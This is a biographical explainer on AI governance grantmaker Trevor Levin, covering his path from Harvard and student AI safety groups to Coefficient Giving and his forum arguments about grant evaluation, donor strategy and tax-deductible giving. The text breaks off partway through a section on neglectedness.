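# Trevor Levin: career and work in AI governance grantmaking

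## Who is Trevor Levin, and what is his job?

Trevor Levin is a grantmaker in AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. He works in Washington, D.C., for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. On 2 July 2026 his staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*, listed him as Program Officer, AI Governance & Policy, and described his focus since joining in June 2023 as US AI policy grantmaking and program strategy. A week later the funder set up a separate team for US AI policy, so the "AI Governance & Policy" part of his title may be out of date.

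Grantmakers find projects, investigate them and recommend which ones a funder should pay for. In AI policy, they influence policy indirectly, by helping decide which think tanks, advocacy groups and researchers have the money to write proposals and talk to officials. Levin came to this work from Harvard and from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit he co-founded for students interested in AI safety.

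Much of Levin's background is in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose core idea is that people should use reason and evidence to do the most good they can. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Many adherents later moved into AI safety, believing that advanced AI could well destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. By September 2026 this had made the movement a target for the Trump administration, which opposes AI regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* notes that Levin's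 employer has given money to the EA community for years. That history is unlikely to make its grants in US AI policy easier to place.

### The funder

Coefficient Giving mostly directs other people's money. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017, but Good Ventures is still its largest source of funds. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes its staff as Good Ventures' "outsourced foundation staff".

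Donors other than Good Ventures now supply a noticeable share of the funding. In a 2025 essay announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving, chief executive Alexander Berger said they gave over $100 million in 2024. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre at Stanford University, Tuna said they gave over $200 million in 2025. That was roughly a fifth of the just over $1 billion the funder directed that year, its highest total so far.

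Coefficient Giving reported in November 2026 that it had directed over $8 billion through more than 6,000 grants since 2014. In June, its home page had still shown "over $5 billion". Giving $3 billion in five months would be three times what the organisation gave in its record year, so part of the increase is probably because the June figure was out of date.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explained that outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, which had become a problem now that the organisation wanted to advise many donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" no longer fit either, because staff had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert in the early years but could not keep this up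 as the organisation grew. The new name refers to the coefficient in algebra, which multiplies whatever stands beside it. On the same day, the funder turned its internal programs into funds that outside donors can join.

The funder chooses causes by three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much more progress additional funding could bring. Within a cause, it looks for the most good per dollar. In some areas staff can measure this fairly directly, for example by checking whether a grant against lead poisoning lowers the lead in children's blood. Nobody can measure the chance of a global catastrophe as directly, and Berger concedes in his essay that formal cost-effectiveness estimates help less there. For such risks, staff rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against one another. Levin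 works in one of the areas that are hard to measure, where much depends on the investigator's judgement.

### The team, before and after July 2026

Levin joined a team that covered all of AI governance. It is part of the funder's global catastrophic risks division, which deals with dangers from advanced AI and from pandemics. Luke Muehlhauser, who heads the team, joined the organisation in 2015 after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The team directed over $140 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's spring 2026 recruitment notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*.

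Some of that money paid for research on what effective AI governance would look like, and some for policy research and advocacy in the United States and abroad. The team also funds field-building, meaning programmes that bring new people into the subject, and technical governance, which includes tests of what AI models can do and methods for checking that parties keep to an agreement. In information security, one of the team's specialities, past grants supported Cybench, a benchmark, and the RAND Corporation's Meselson Center, which produced a report on protecting the trained weights of AI models.

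US policy was a separate specialism within the team. The spring notice advertised for grantmakers who would build up American policy organisations and "political coalitions". The suitable candidates it described were a technical expert comfortable working with Washington policymakers, someone who understood how coalitions form and shift, and a strategist who had run or funded issue campaigns. Levin's area therefore includes organised politics as well as think-tank papers.

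On 9 July 2026 the funder transferred this specialism from Muehlhauser to Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress. Coefficient Giving announced in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) that Watney would oversee US AI policy, government relations and a fund for economic growth. Muehlhauser had helped to recruit him so that he could hand over the US portfolio. Muehlhauser renamed his own team AI Governance & International Policy, and Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* now lists a matching title for him. His team may still make some US grants, though the funder hopes that Watney's team will eventually take over all of them.

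It is unconfirmed whether Levin ended up on Watney's team or Muehlhauser's. The announcement does not mention him, and his staff page of 2 July predates it. His speciality suggests Watney's team, as does the move of a colleague, Zachary Atran, who advises on US AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* listed Atran in AI Governance & Policy in July and in U.S. AI Policy by September. But the handover was to be gradual, and Levin has also worked on strategy for the older team, so he could have stayed with Muehlhauser.

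The new team was still hiring its founding members that summer. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a job notice with a 2 August deadline, describes the aim of building "durable cross-partisan coalitions" and stronger institutions for governing AI. It requires everyone to work in person at the Washington office, where Levin was already based.

### What a program officer does

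The two recruitment notices list almost the same tasks for grantmakers at every level. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), three grantmakers, including Levin, describe what those tasks involve in practice.

Grantmakers often start work before anyone has applied for money. The funder wants them to decide which projects and organisations ought to exist, then look for people to start them. Abbey Chaver, who handles AI security on the governance team, began by mapping the research that seemed most necessary, estimated how many people were working on each strand, and started filling the gaps. Chris Bakerlee, on the biosecurity team, found a master's graduate in Europe by asking a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, he recommended several months of full support so that the graduate could leave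 a job and move into biosecurity.

The investigation comes next. The notices define it as a practical research project on one question: "Should this project be funded, and at what level?" In a longer investigation that Bakerlee describes, an organisation called ERA, which had already taken on fellows in AI and in biosecurity, proposed a new fellowship on the overlap between the two. Bakerlee tested the proposal's assumptions, asked colleagues about ERA's track record, thought through how the programme was supposed to work and what harm it might do, requested more information and gave advice on the structure. The process took just under two months from proposal to grant. He may have 6 to 12 such investigations open at once, and he gives them different amounts of attention.

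The grantmaker then writes up the case and recommends a decision. Levin mentions "decision-makers" who read these documents, so someone else evidently makes the final decision. Neither notice specifies who approves grants or how often recommendations are rejected.

After making a grant, the grantmaker keeps in touch with the recipient so that each side hears how the project and the funding are working. According to the notices, program officers also "own a significant fraction of their team's strategy", design new grantmaking initiatives, manage several people, or do some combination of these. Associate program officers, one rank below, lead complex projects and look after a sub-area. Senior program officers, one rank above, run a whole program area or a small team.

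Each grantmaker directs a large amount of money. In the spring notice, the funder said that grantmakers in its catastrophic-risks division direct an average of more than $10 million a year each, and that many direct over $50 million in their first year. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its staff wrote that a new AI grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year and might well exceed $100 million. These figures come from people trying to fill vacancies, who had good reason to emphasize how much a new colleague could do, and none is specific to Levin.

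The best record of Levin's own duties is the "representative recent Tuesday" he described in May 2026. He began with a short meeting with his manager to set the day's priorities. He and a couple of teammates then spent an hour on a call with an applicant for a large grant, going through questions that had come up when they read the proposal. Next he spent a couple of hours on email, much of it from people who wanted his opinion of a proposal or a suggested candidate for a vacancy. After lunch he talked with another funder about whether to jointly investigate something outside his team's usual scope, and with a grantee to agree what would count as success for their project. He finished with two hours on a grant write-up.

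That day included investigation, recommendation and follow-up. Levin also says he has worked on "broader team strategy and prioritization", which agrees with his staff page, but he doesn't describe what part of the strategy was his. The remaining duties are documented only for posts like his in general. No public account describes Levin recruiting a founder, launching a grant programme or managing staff, though he may well have done all three, since the funder asks its program officers to do such work.

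### His titles since 2023

Levin started as a Program Associate. His entry on The Org, a site that compiles career details, lists him in that post from June 2023. An early version of his profile on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, gives the same title under his username at the time, levin. Neither page is dated. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Our Team* page included a short biography of him, but its text did not give his title.

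Levin's next title, Associate Program Officer, appears in his later forum profile, under the name tlevin. The profile still showed that title in May 2026, but it was out of date. Coefficient Giving had listed him as Program Officer by 3 April, and used the same title on 1 May when it published his account of his Tuesday. The date of the promotion is uncertain. The profile names his employer as Coefficient Giving, so he must have edited it after the organization changed its name in November 2025. If his title was still correct when he made that edit, he was promoted between then and 3 April. But he may have updated only the employer's name.

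It is unknown whether Levin was ever a Senior Program Associate, a rank between his first two known titles. A colleague who joined two months after him has held that title. Neither the April nor the July version of his staff page supports calling him a Senior Program Officer, the rank above his current one.

The same colleague's entry, Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell*, also lists the areas in which Hazell has led grant investigations, including legal research, evaluations of AI capabilities and strategic communications. Levin's entry has no such list, names no grant he led or organisation he recommended, and gives no total for the money he has directed. Since changing its name, the funder has also stopped keeping its grants in a central database, and each fund now features its own selection.

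## How did he come to work on AI governance?

Levin worked in housing, went to law school and organised student groups before he became a grantmaker. Effective altruism influenced him early, and he used its career advice in a newspaper column he wrote before his final year at Harvard.

### Harvard, housing and law school

Levin earned a BA in Social Studies, Harvard's interdisciplinary social science degree, in the class of 2019. He wrote a column every two weeks for the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson. *Ethics of Selling Out*, his column from August 2018, when his classmates were starting to look for jobs, was about the complaint that graduates who go into consulting, technology or finance betray their ideals.

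Levin thought the term "selling out" lumped together very different choices. He relied on 80,000 Hours, then the careers-advice wing of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which rated consulting among the best first jobs for someone who wants to do good, because consultants gain useful skills and contacts. Well-paid graduates could also "earn to give" by donating a substantial share of their salary to highly effective charities. He was more critical of the banks that had helped cause the financial crisis. He also doubted that many would-be public-interest lawyers keep to their plans once they have six figures of law school debt.

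He worried most that people who take a prestigious job as a stepping stone may grow comfortable and never leave. He had no objection to consulting or law school as a "launch pad" for something like policymaking, provided they did move on. Levin himself later went to law school and then into policy, though there is no sign that he planned this in 2018. Nearly six years later, commenting on the EA Forum as tlevin, he still thought a typical Harvard student would do more good by taking a high-paying job and donating. But he advised the most committed students to study the world's biggest problems first, and thought many of them could quickly excel at direct work such as think-tank research on AI policy.

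His first known job after the column was as an assistant project manager at CAMBA Housing Ventures, a nonprofit housing developer, according to Open Philanthropy. The Org also lists work in legal assistance and research, and a teaching fellowship at Harvard under Joshua Greene, a psychologist who studies moral judgement. None of these posts has a public date. Levin calls Greene "my former boss" and recommends his book *Moral Tribes*. In Levin's summary, people's evolved moral instincts usually serve them well, and the hard part is noticing when a situation calls for careful philosophy instead.

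Levin then enrolled in Harvard's joint JD/MPP program, which combines a law degree with a master's in public policy. It is unclear whether he finished it. Coefficient Giving says he was "a student in" the program and mentions no degree other than his BA. The Org listed his enrolment as "ongoing" alongside his job at Open Philanthropy.

At some point he was also co-president of Harvard EA, the university's effective altruism group. He wrote curricula and lesson plans for EA "fellowships", which in student groups are usually discussion courses. In April 2022 he published a forum post urging university groups to hold more retreats, and by the end of that year he had organised two large ones on AI safety.

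### The case for technical research, June 2022

Levin's first long argument about AI careers favoured technical work over policy. In a forum post dated 30 June 2022, under the username tlevin, he argued that far more effective altruists early in their careers should try AI safety technical research, the scientific work of making AI systems behave as intended. He estimated that only 100 to 200 people were doing it full time.

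The argument had three steps:

1. People cannot know whether they would be very good at something until they try it. EAs who might do well in policy or philosophy tend to be good at building models of how things work, so they have some chance of being good at technical research too.
2. Careers differ enormously in how much good they do. People should therefore start with whichever career would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and work down the list from there.
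3. Technical safety research is at the top of that list. AI could become very powerful, and researchers had made little progress on getting it to do what people want. Policy work and community-building would pay off only if technical researchers solved that problem at some point.

Someone with even a small chance of excelling should therefore spend a few months finding out, for example by taking a course in AI or writing clear summaries of existing research. Anyone who found themselves "completely bored and miserable" could quit.

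Levin was about 90% confident that more EAs should be planning on technical research than were doing so, and about 70% confident that over half of early-career EAs should try it. The second figure was lower mainly because researchers disagreed about how much talent the work required. Some thought that only a handful of extraordinary minds could make a difference, and that even someone at the 99th percentile would be "basically useless". Others, including people at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, saw plenty of useful work for people who were merely very good. Levin thought this view was likely enough to be right to justify trying.

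He also suspected that many people ruled themselves out for social reasons. Technical researchers were few but highly visible in the EA community, so newcomers compared themselves with them and retreated to subjects where they already felt competent. He countered that adding 0.01% to the world's technical safety work does more good than adding 0.1% to its policy and philosophy work if the technical work is more than ten times as valuable. The arithmetic is right, but the case for technical work depends on that factor of ten, and Levin gave no estimate to support it.

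A commenter called Locke_USA objected that AI policy research was badly neglected too, and that time spent on technical study was time not spent learning how policy works. The commenter added that a computer science degree might help a policy career, but a few months of teaching oneself machine learning could set it back. Levin found these points strong. He had recommended that most policy professionals build "fairly deep" technical familiarity, but now accepted that people heading for applied policy research or government should probably not spend months on it. He also changed his claim that "most" early-career EAs should try technical research to "the plurality".

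Another exchange under the post was about how much good a person loses by delaying their career by a year. A commenter objected that Levin had treated AI as certain to arrive in 20 years, and suggested assuming a fixed chance of arrival each year instead. If that chance is 5%, and a person's productivity grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level, starting a year late reduces the good they do over a lifetime by 6.6%. A year spent on something else is then worthwhile if it makes all their later work about 7% better.

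Levin replied that the choice he had in mind was "do AI-related community-building for a year vs. start policy career now". He thought a constant 5% would make community-building look worse than it was if the danger was low for a decade and rose in the 2030s. The commenter tried 2% a year for ten years and 7% after that, and the loss from delay rose to about 8%. But the commenter also advised working out the value of community-building separately, so the exchange did not settle the choice. Levin did not say that the choice was his own, but it closely matches what he did next. He spent most of the following year building up student groups and then took a job in policy.

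### A fellowship in governance

Levin was also a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, most likely in 2022. His employer's biography doesn't give the year, but on 6 July 2022 he posted a question on the EA Forum that a new fellow might ask, about what work existed on how wealth would be distributed after artificial general intelligence arrives.

Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project while getting to know the field and the people in it, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022). Some extend earlier work, and others start on new subjects. The Org lists Levin's topic as the effect of immigration policy on the distribution of AI talent. That would have suited a student of law and public policy, since visa rules help determine which countries' laboratories and universities can hire the researchers they want.

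If 2022 is the right year, Levin was working on governance the same summer he was urging others to try technical research. His argument allowed for this because he exempted people with good reason to think they would be exceptional at another high-priority career, and he thought basic technical knowledge would help AI strategy researchers.

### Student groups at Harvard and MIT

In autumn 2022 Levin helped run two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), as Director of Governance Programs for both. Alexander "Xander" Davies had started HAIST that spring, and Levin had praised it in his June post as a model for other groups.

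The groups grew quickly. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, which the organisers posted in December 2022, describes a three-month expansion from one weekly paper-reading group of about 15 students. Over 230 people applied for a new introductory course. About 130 enrolled, in 13 weekly reading groups, and around 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote. HAIST opened an office near its members, and a research programme paired 20 students with mentors. In March 2023, Nyandoro's Crimson report *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* put HAIST's membership at 35 Harvard and MIT students.

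The organisers presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem and only secondarily as a way to do good. They advertised in advanced mathematics and computer science classes and asked well-connected members to message their friends. They also had students do the readings during meetings, over food, instead of beforehand. The organisers thought this greatly improved comprehension and discussion.

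Levin's side of the work was smaller. The groups ran two weekly courses on AI governance, and 14 of the 15 participants stayed until the end of the term. Retention was much higher than in the introductory course, but 15 people are too few to show that the governance courses were better, and these participants may have been more interested in the subject from the start.

He and Kuhan Jeyapragasan also organised two retreats, which 85 people attended in total. Guests came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organisations, including Open Philanthropy, which hired Levin the following year. Several participants at each retreat said it had made them significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment research or a related field such as governance. The organisers considered the retreats "unusually impactful", but they were judging their own events, and participants may have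 overestimated how much an exciting weekend would change their plans.

They acknowledged that many more students dropped out at MIT, where the programme started late and had no office. The research programme began only in late October, so most of its students did little research that term. The introductory course took so much effort that experienced members had too little to do. It also left the most popular technical material until weeks seven and eight, after many people had quit.

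### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

Student groups lose their leaders every year or so, and these two now had an office, paid-for retreats and over a dozen organisers. On 2 December 2022, four of the organisers announced a permanent organisation, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). The founders were Levin, Jeyapragasan, Davies and someone the announcement calls only Alexandra.

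CBAI aimed to get more talented researchers working on reducing risks from advanced AI by supporting research, outreach and shared facilities around Boston. Its plan covered both governance and technical alignment. It began by supporting HAIST and MAIA and organising a machine-learning bootcamp for January 2023, modelled on a course by Redwood Research. It was also hiring full-time staff. According to The Org, Levin directed CBAI's programmes in governance, policy and strategy.

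With CBAI's support, HAIST and MAIA invited applications for a larger event in Levin's area, a workshop on AI governance in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington, from 17 to 20 February 2023. The organisers offered to pay for travel and accommodation. The announcement, *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)*, appears among Levin's posts on both forums.

They had two kinds of participant in mind: students and young professionals from anywhere who already knew something about catastrophic risks from AI, and Harvard and MIT students who were interested in AI policy but new to those risks. The second group would first attend three two-hour discussion sessions. The planned topics included the hardware, algorithms and data that drive AI progress, and how governments might use each as a point of control. Participants would also discuss international coordination,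 meet people working in technology policy and national security, and act out public and private responses to an AI crisis.

The organisers were especially interested in people with technical backgrounds who wanted to explore governance. Eight months earlier, Levin had been encouraging people who leaned towards policy to try technical work.

### The reversal of May 2023

In May 2023 Levin added a note to the top of his June 2022 post, saying he no longer endorsed its conclusion. He now thought that most early-career EAs should try to contribute to AI governance, through research, policy work, advocacy or something else, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very strong fit for another path.

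He had changed his mind about how much progress was possible in each field. He wrote that governance and policy now looked "more tractable than I thought", and that alignment research looked less so. He stood by much of the reasoning, particularly the advice to start with the most important career and give it up only for good reasons, but he now put governance at the top of the list instead of technical research.

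The note gives no reason why governance had come to look more promising. One likely influence is the European Union's AI Act. Levin later recalled realising, in the second quarter of 2023, that the law might do much more than he had expected about the future systems that worried him most.

Levin joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance team the next month. The dates do not establish that he changed his mind before deciding to change jobs. Recruitment often takes months, so he may well have been applying, or even have accepted the job, before he wrote the note. Preparing for a job in governance could also have made him more optimistic about it. He had been researching and teaching the subject for some time, so the move was a smaller break than it would seem from the note alone.

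### Open Philanthropy's grants to CBAI

Levin's new employer was already funding the organisation he had co-founded. It had awarded CBAI $672,370 before he arrived. Afterwards it awarded about $2.5 million more, not counting a grant for office space whose date is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* and Open Philanthropy's own announcements give these amounts:

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
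|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2023 | $284,629 (two grants) | Machine-learning bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge; student research at Harvard and MIT | Open Philanthropy |
| Before June 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and education, including the Harvard and MIT groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
| Later in 2023 | $38,220 | Workshop for organisers of university groups | Open Philanthropy |
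| Later in 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach at Harvard | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | Running costs and office space for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| After August 2023 | $66,950 | Workshop for organisers of university groups | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $78,000 | Workshop for organisers of university groups | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs for MAIA and the Harvard group, by then called the AI Safety Student Team | Good Ventures |

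The earlier announcements list these grants under a programme for "growing and empowering the community" of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The two from 2024 use the name Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which is probably the same programme renamed. None of the money came from the budget for AI governance, where Levin works.

Tax filings can make CBAI appear to have had more independent backers than it did, because they show other organisations making the payments. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which summarises those filings, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the largest funder, with $2.4 million over 2023 and 2024. The foundation was evidently paying out grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended. Its 2023 payment was $550,000, the same as the Harvard grant in the table, and its 2024 payment of $1,849,420 equals the sum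 of the two largest grants and the $66,950 workshop grant.

The other two funders were the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the Good Ventures Foundation. Together the three gave CBAI about $3.5 million over the two years, roughly equal to its total reported revenue. CBAI therefore depended almost completely on Levin's employer and that employer's main donor.

Levin kept a formal role at CBAI after changing jobs. The organisation's 2024 filing, as Grantable reproduces it, lists him as secretary, working one hour, presumably per week, without pay. Jeyapragasan was president on the same terms, and Sam Marks, who had organised the groups' introductory course in 2022, was a board member. CBAI is still the parent organisation of both student groups. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* names Coefficient Giving as the group's funder and puts its membership in the hundreds.

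## How does he think grants and donations should be judged?

Levin has set out his views on this mainly in forum comments, often while defending his employer or one of its grantees.

### Working inside the funder

In the second half of 2023, someone on the EA Forum criticised Open Philanthropy as a place to work, saying that it sometimes pressed organisations not to disrupt the status quo, that any one hire was replaceable because so many people wanted its jobs, and that staff found it hard to steer from within. Levin, who had worked there for a few months, replied as tlevin. He drew on his own observations and warned that colleagues might disagree.

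He didn't think anyone working on AI there felt good about the status quo. His example was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Staff were excited about it and spent time finding more signatories. The statement came out just before Levin started, so he probably knew of this effort through colleagues. He also confirmed that staff, when asked, will tell an organisation, even one they don't fund, that they think its plan is counterproductive. Part of the criticism therefore still applies, because an organisation that hopes for a grant may drop a plan its likeliest funder dislikes, whether or not anyone meant to apply pressure.

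On replaceability, he thought the jobs needed a rare combination of traits, though he admitted the "risk of self-flattery". He also disagreed that the funder was hard to steer. He said senior staff held strong opinions in some areas but engaged with junior colleagues and sometimes changed their minds, though he named no decision that a junior colleague had changed. He also argued that AI was moving so fast that a new hire could shape strategy on subjects nobody had yet worked through.

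Those unexplored subjects were also why he called the shortage of grantmakers "a serious bottleneck". In a discussion of the EU's AI Act that December, he wrote that the funder was keen to support advocacy and communications but had taken a while to hire people who could learn the area and start making grants. So a good project may go unfunded because nobody has had time to look at it.

### The Horizon fellowship

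Levin has recommended donating to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps technical experts move into government and policy jobs. His employer also funds it. His colleague Nick Gabrieli made the case for Horizon in a list of staff suggestions for individual donors (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Gabrieli wrote that fellows had found posts with both parties in Congress, in government agencies and in think tanks, and that their hosts gave near-perfect satisfaction ratings. He cautioned that many fellows work on issues other than catastrophic risk. By the end of 2025 Horizon had helped over 150 people into technology policy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

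Michael Dickens, who reviews charities for his own giving, put Horizon under "Would not fund" in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024). Levin later argued, in an exchange collected in *All of tlevin's Comments + Replies*, that fellows' public output is a poor measure of any talent programme. He preferred to look at where participants go soon afterwards and how good they are. He thought Horizon "objectively strong" on the first measure. He could share little evidence on the second, but he had spent some time on the question and thought the fellows were good on average. He acknowledged that this was not a very satisfying answer.

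Dickens accepted that the fellows were talented and that Horizon placed them well. He worried that they might not use their positions to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). He thought their published work was more relevant to that question.

Placements are easy to check and are good evidence that Horizon can get people into influential offices, but they don't show what fellows do there or whether they would have found similar jobs anyway. Levin's private assessment could cover fellows' motives and judgement, but outsiders can't test it, and he works for Horizon's funder. Publications give some idea of what a fellow cares about, but congressional aides do much of their work in memos and draft bills that never carry their names, so having few publications is weak evidence against them.

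The argument continued in *samin's shortform*, where samin warned donors that Horizon's people were mostly not focused on existential risk. Someone replied that Horizon had never claimed they were, and that no organisation with that focus could place fellows as successfully. Another commenter reported that Dickens was 55% confident that Horizon does more harm than good. Dickens still hadn't seen a compelling reason from the people who recommended it. Under *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, one commenter defended the mixture of fellows as deliberate, while another believed some were working against efforts to reduce existential risk. Settling this would take a record of what fellows worked on in their placements and what changed as a result.

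### Adverse selection

A donor who finds a promising project still short of money should ask why nobody else has funded it. Better-informed funders may have investigated and said no, perhaps for reasons they keep private. If so, the projects still looking for money will be worse on average than they appear, a problem grantmakers call adverse selection.

Levin raised the problem with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, which had built an AI tool called Manival to score grant applications. Chen replied that users could have the tool search for warning signs, such as Open Philanthropy turning down a project it had once funded. But he thought adverse selection wasted very little compared with what the field could gain by growing. He was more concerned about the shortage of great projects and of donors ready to give, and about how long it takes to learn whether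 a grant worked.

Levin agreed that these problems were bigger in general, but thought adverse selection might be easier to do something about. In his reply, posted as tlevin, he was most worried about it when:

- the gift is large, because a small grant to one person can usually do little damage and is more likely to have escaped big funders' notice
- the organisation or person has been around for a while, so others have had time to look
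- the project is risky.

He advised donors in these situations, especially those giving six figures or more, to consult professional grantmakers, and gave the address of Open Philanthropy's advisory service. The advice is sensible, though it gives the largest funder even more influence over what other people support. Levin also tried Manival on an applicant he knew. The score was surprisingly low, and one version deducted points for missing information about the team, although the application contained plenty.

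### The case for donating to AI risk reduction

In *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, tlevin (2024) argued that small donors can still add something, though many donors worried about AI assume their gifts replace money a large funder would have given anyway. He was writing in a personal capacity, and several senior colleagues had argued with him about it. His post came out on the same day as Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of suggestions, and a commenter on that list raised the concern about replacing a large funder's money for most of the suggestions.

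Levin described four cases where individual donors have an advantage. Some organisations would be less effective, or less independent, if most of their money came from one big funder. Some opportunities, such as an event or a career change, come up too fast for large funders to find and assess. The law limits the size of some gifts, including those to political campaigns. And large funders have decided to stay out of certain areas. Asked for examples of these areas, he named some forms of policy advocacy and research into which beings deserve moral concern.

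Donors can give directly or through a pooled fund run by professional grantmakers. Giving directly is faster, can reach political groups that a fund may be unable to support, and doesn't require the donor to defer to anyone. A fund saves the donor time and may bring better tax treatment. Levin suggested Epoch, which researches trends in AI, for a quick, deductible gift.

He thought people who work on AI risk had a particular reason to donate within their field, since they hear about opportunities early and can judge them better than most donors. Many prefer to spread their giving across causes in case they are wrong about AI, which he thought made more sense for a movement or a large foundation than for one person. He compared donations to jobs, since few people would try to do more good by working half-time in two different causes.

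Some of his colleagues gave differently. In Open Philanthropy's *Where Open Phil Staff are Making Personal Donations in 2024*, Javier Prieto, who worked on forecasting, preferred to support global health because his job already dealt with catastrophic risks. Melanie Basnak avoided giving to organisations she worked with, to keep her professional and personal giving separate. Jake Mendel, who worked on technical AI safety, was wary of putting all his work and money into one area but was becoming more open to it.

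Basnak's concern also came up in the replies to *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*. A commenter was nervous about people funding those they work and socialise with, and Levin agreed that donors should apply "a pretty strong penalty" to such gifts. This weakens his case somewhat, because the professional networks that help insiders find projects early often also create conflicts of interest. Levin suggested looking for work that insiders can judge well but that strangers far away would carry out.

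He was less sure about when to give. In a later comment, tlevin judged the arguments for giving now and giving later roughly equal, and preferred to split his donations evenly between the two. Early gifts can compound, for example by bringing in people who then recruit others. Waiting gives a donor time to learn, and one large gift may let an organisation hire someone when ten small ones would not. *We need unhobbled donors* argues more strongly for giving early, on the grounds that a wave of new philanthropic money is coming and individuals should start neglected projects before it arrives.

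### Tax deductions and political advocacy

American donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income. These charities may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group on the 2024 list, can lobby much more, but gifts to it are not deductible.

In *tlevin's quick takes*, Levin calculated what the deduction is worth to a single San Franciscan who earns $500,000 and has a marginal tax rate of 42.53%. Each deductible dollar costs this donor 57.47 cents, so if they are willing to give up $10,000 of after-tax income, they can donate $10,000 ÷ 0.5747, or about $17,400, and save about $7,400 in taxes. The charity then receives 1.74 times what the donor gives up. If their employer matches the gift one for one, the charity receives $34,800, or 3.48 times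 as much as the donor gives up.

Levin thought some donors with high tax rates should not limit themselves to deductible gifts, because other donors have high tax rates too, and some of those also have an employer match. Suppose two donors with high tax rates each give up $10,000 after any tax savings, and only one has a match. If the matched donor gives to a charity, which is deductible, and the other gives to an advocacy group, which is not, the charity gets $34,800 and the group gets $10,000. If they swap, the group still gets $10,000, but the charity gets only $17,400.

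Levin argued that donors without a match should therefore consider non-deductible gifts. If too many of them give only to charities, he argued, advocacy groups and political campaigns will struggle to raise money and will often offer the best remaining opportunities. He didn't think donating shares changed this argument much. Donors can avoid capital gains tax by giving a charity shares that have risen in value, but he believed they could often do the same when giving to a 501(c)(4).

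Commenters on *Consider whether you're comparatively advantaged to give to non-tax-deductible things* made two corrections. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, noted that Google matches only $10,000 per person, so many donations from its staff are probably unmatched. If so, donors without a match are at less of a disadvantage than Levin supposed, and have less reason to switch to non-deductible giving. Another commenter, Jason, disputed Levin's claim that gifts to a new charity still awaiting 501(c)(3) status are not deductible. If the charity applies within 27 months of its creation, approval is backdated to its founding, and donors can amend their tax returns. Jason still thought Levin's broader point held, because employer matching schemes and donor-advised funds may refuse to pay a charity before it is approved.

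Since 2026, donors have also been unable to deduct the first part of their giving, up to 0.5% of their income. For Levin's San Franciscan, that is about $2,500, so the same after-tax cost now funds a slightly smaller gift.

The choice also depends on how much more useful unrestricted money is to the recipient. For Levin's unmatched donor, a dollar to a 501(c)(4) has to do as much good as $1.74 to a charity. In *When is a dollar not a dollar?*, Quirk suspects that some organisations value 501(c)(4) money more than twice as highly as 501(c)(3) money, and others only 1.2 to 1.5 times as highly. *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might* uses a factor of 1.5. On these estimates, the donor should switch to 501(c)(4) giving for some organisations but not others.

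### The argument about neglectedness

Levin's employer chooses causes by the three criteria that effective altruists call importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the formal version, the three multiply together:

*good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

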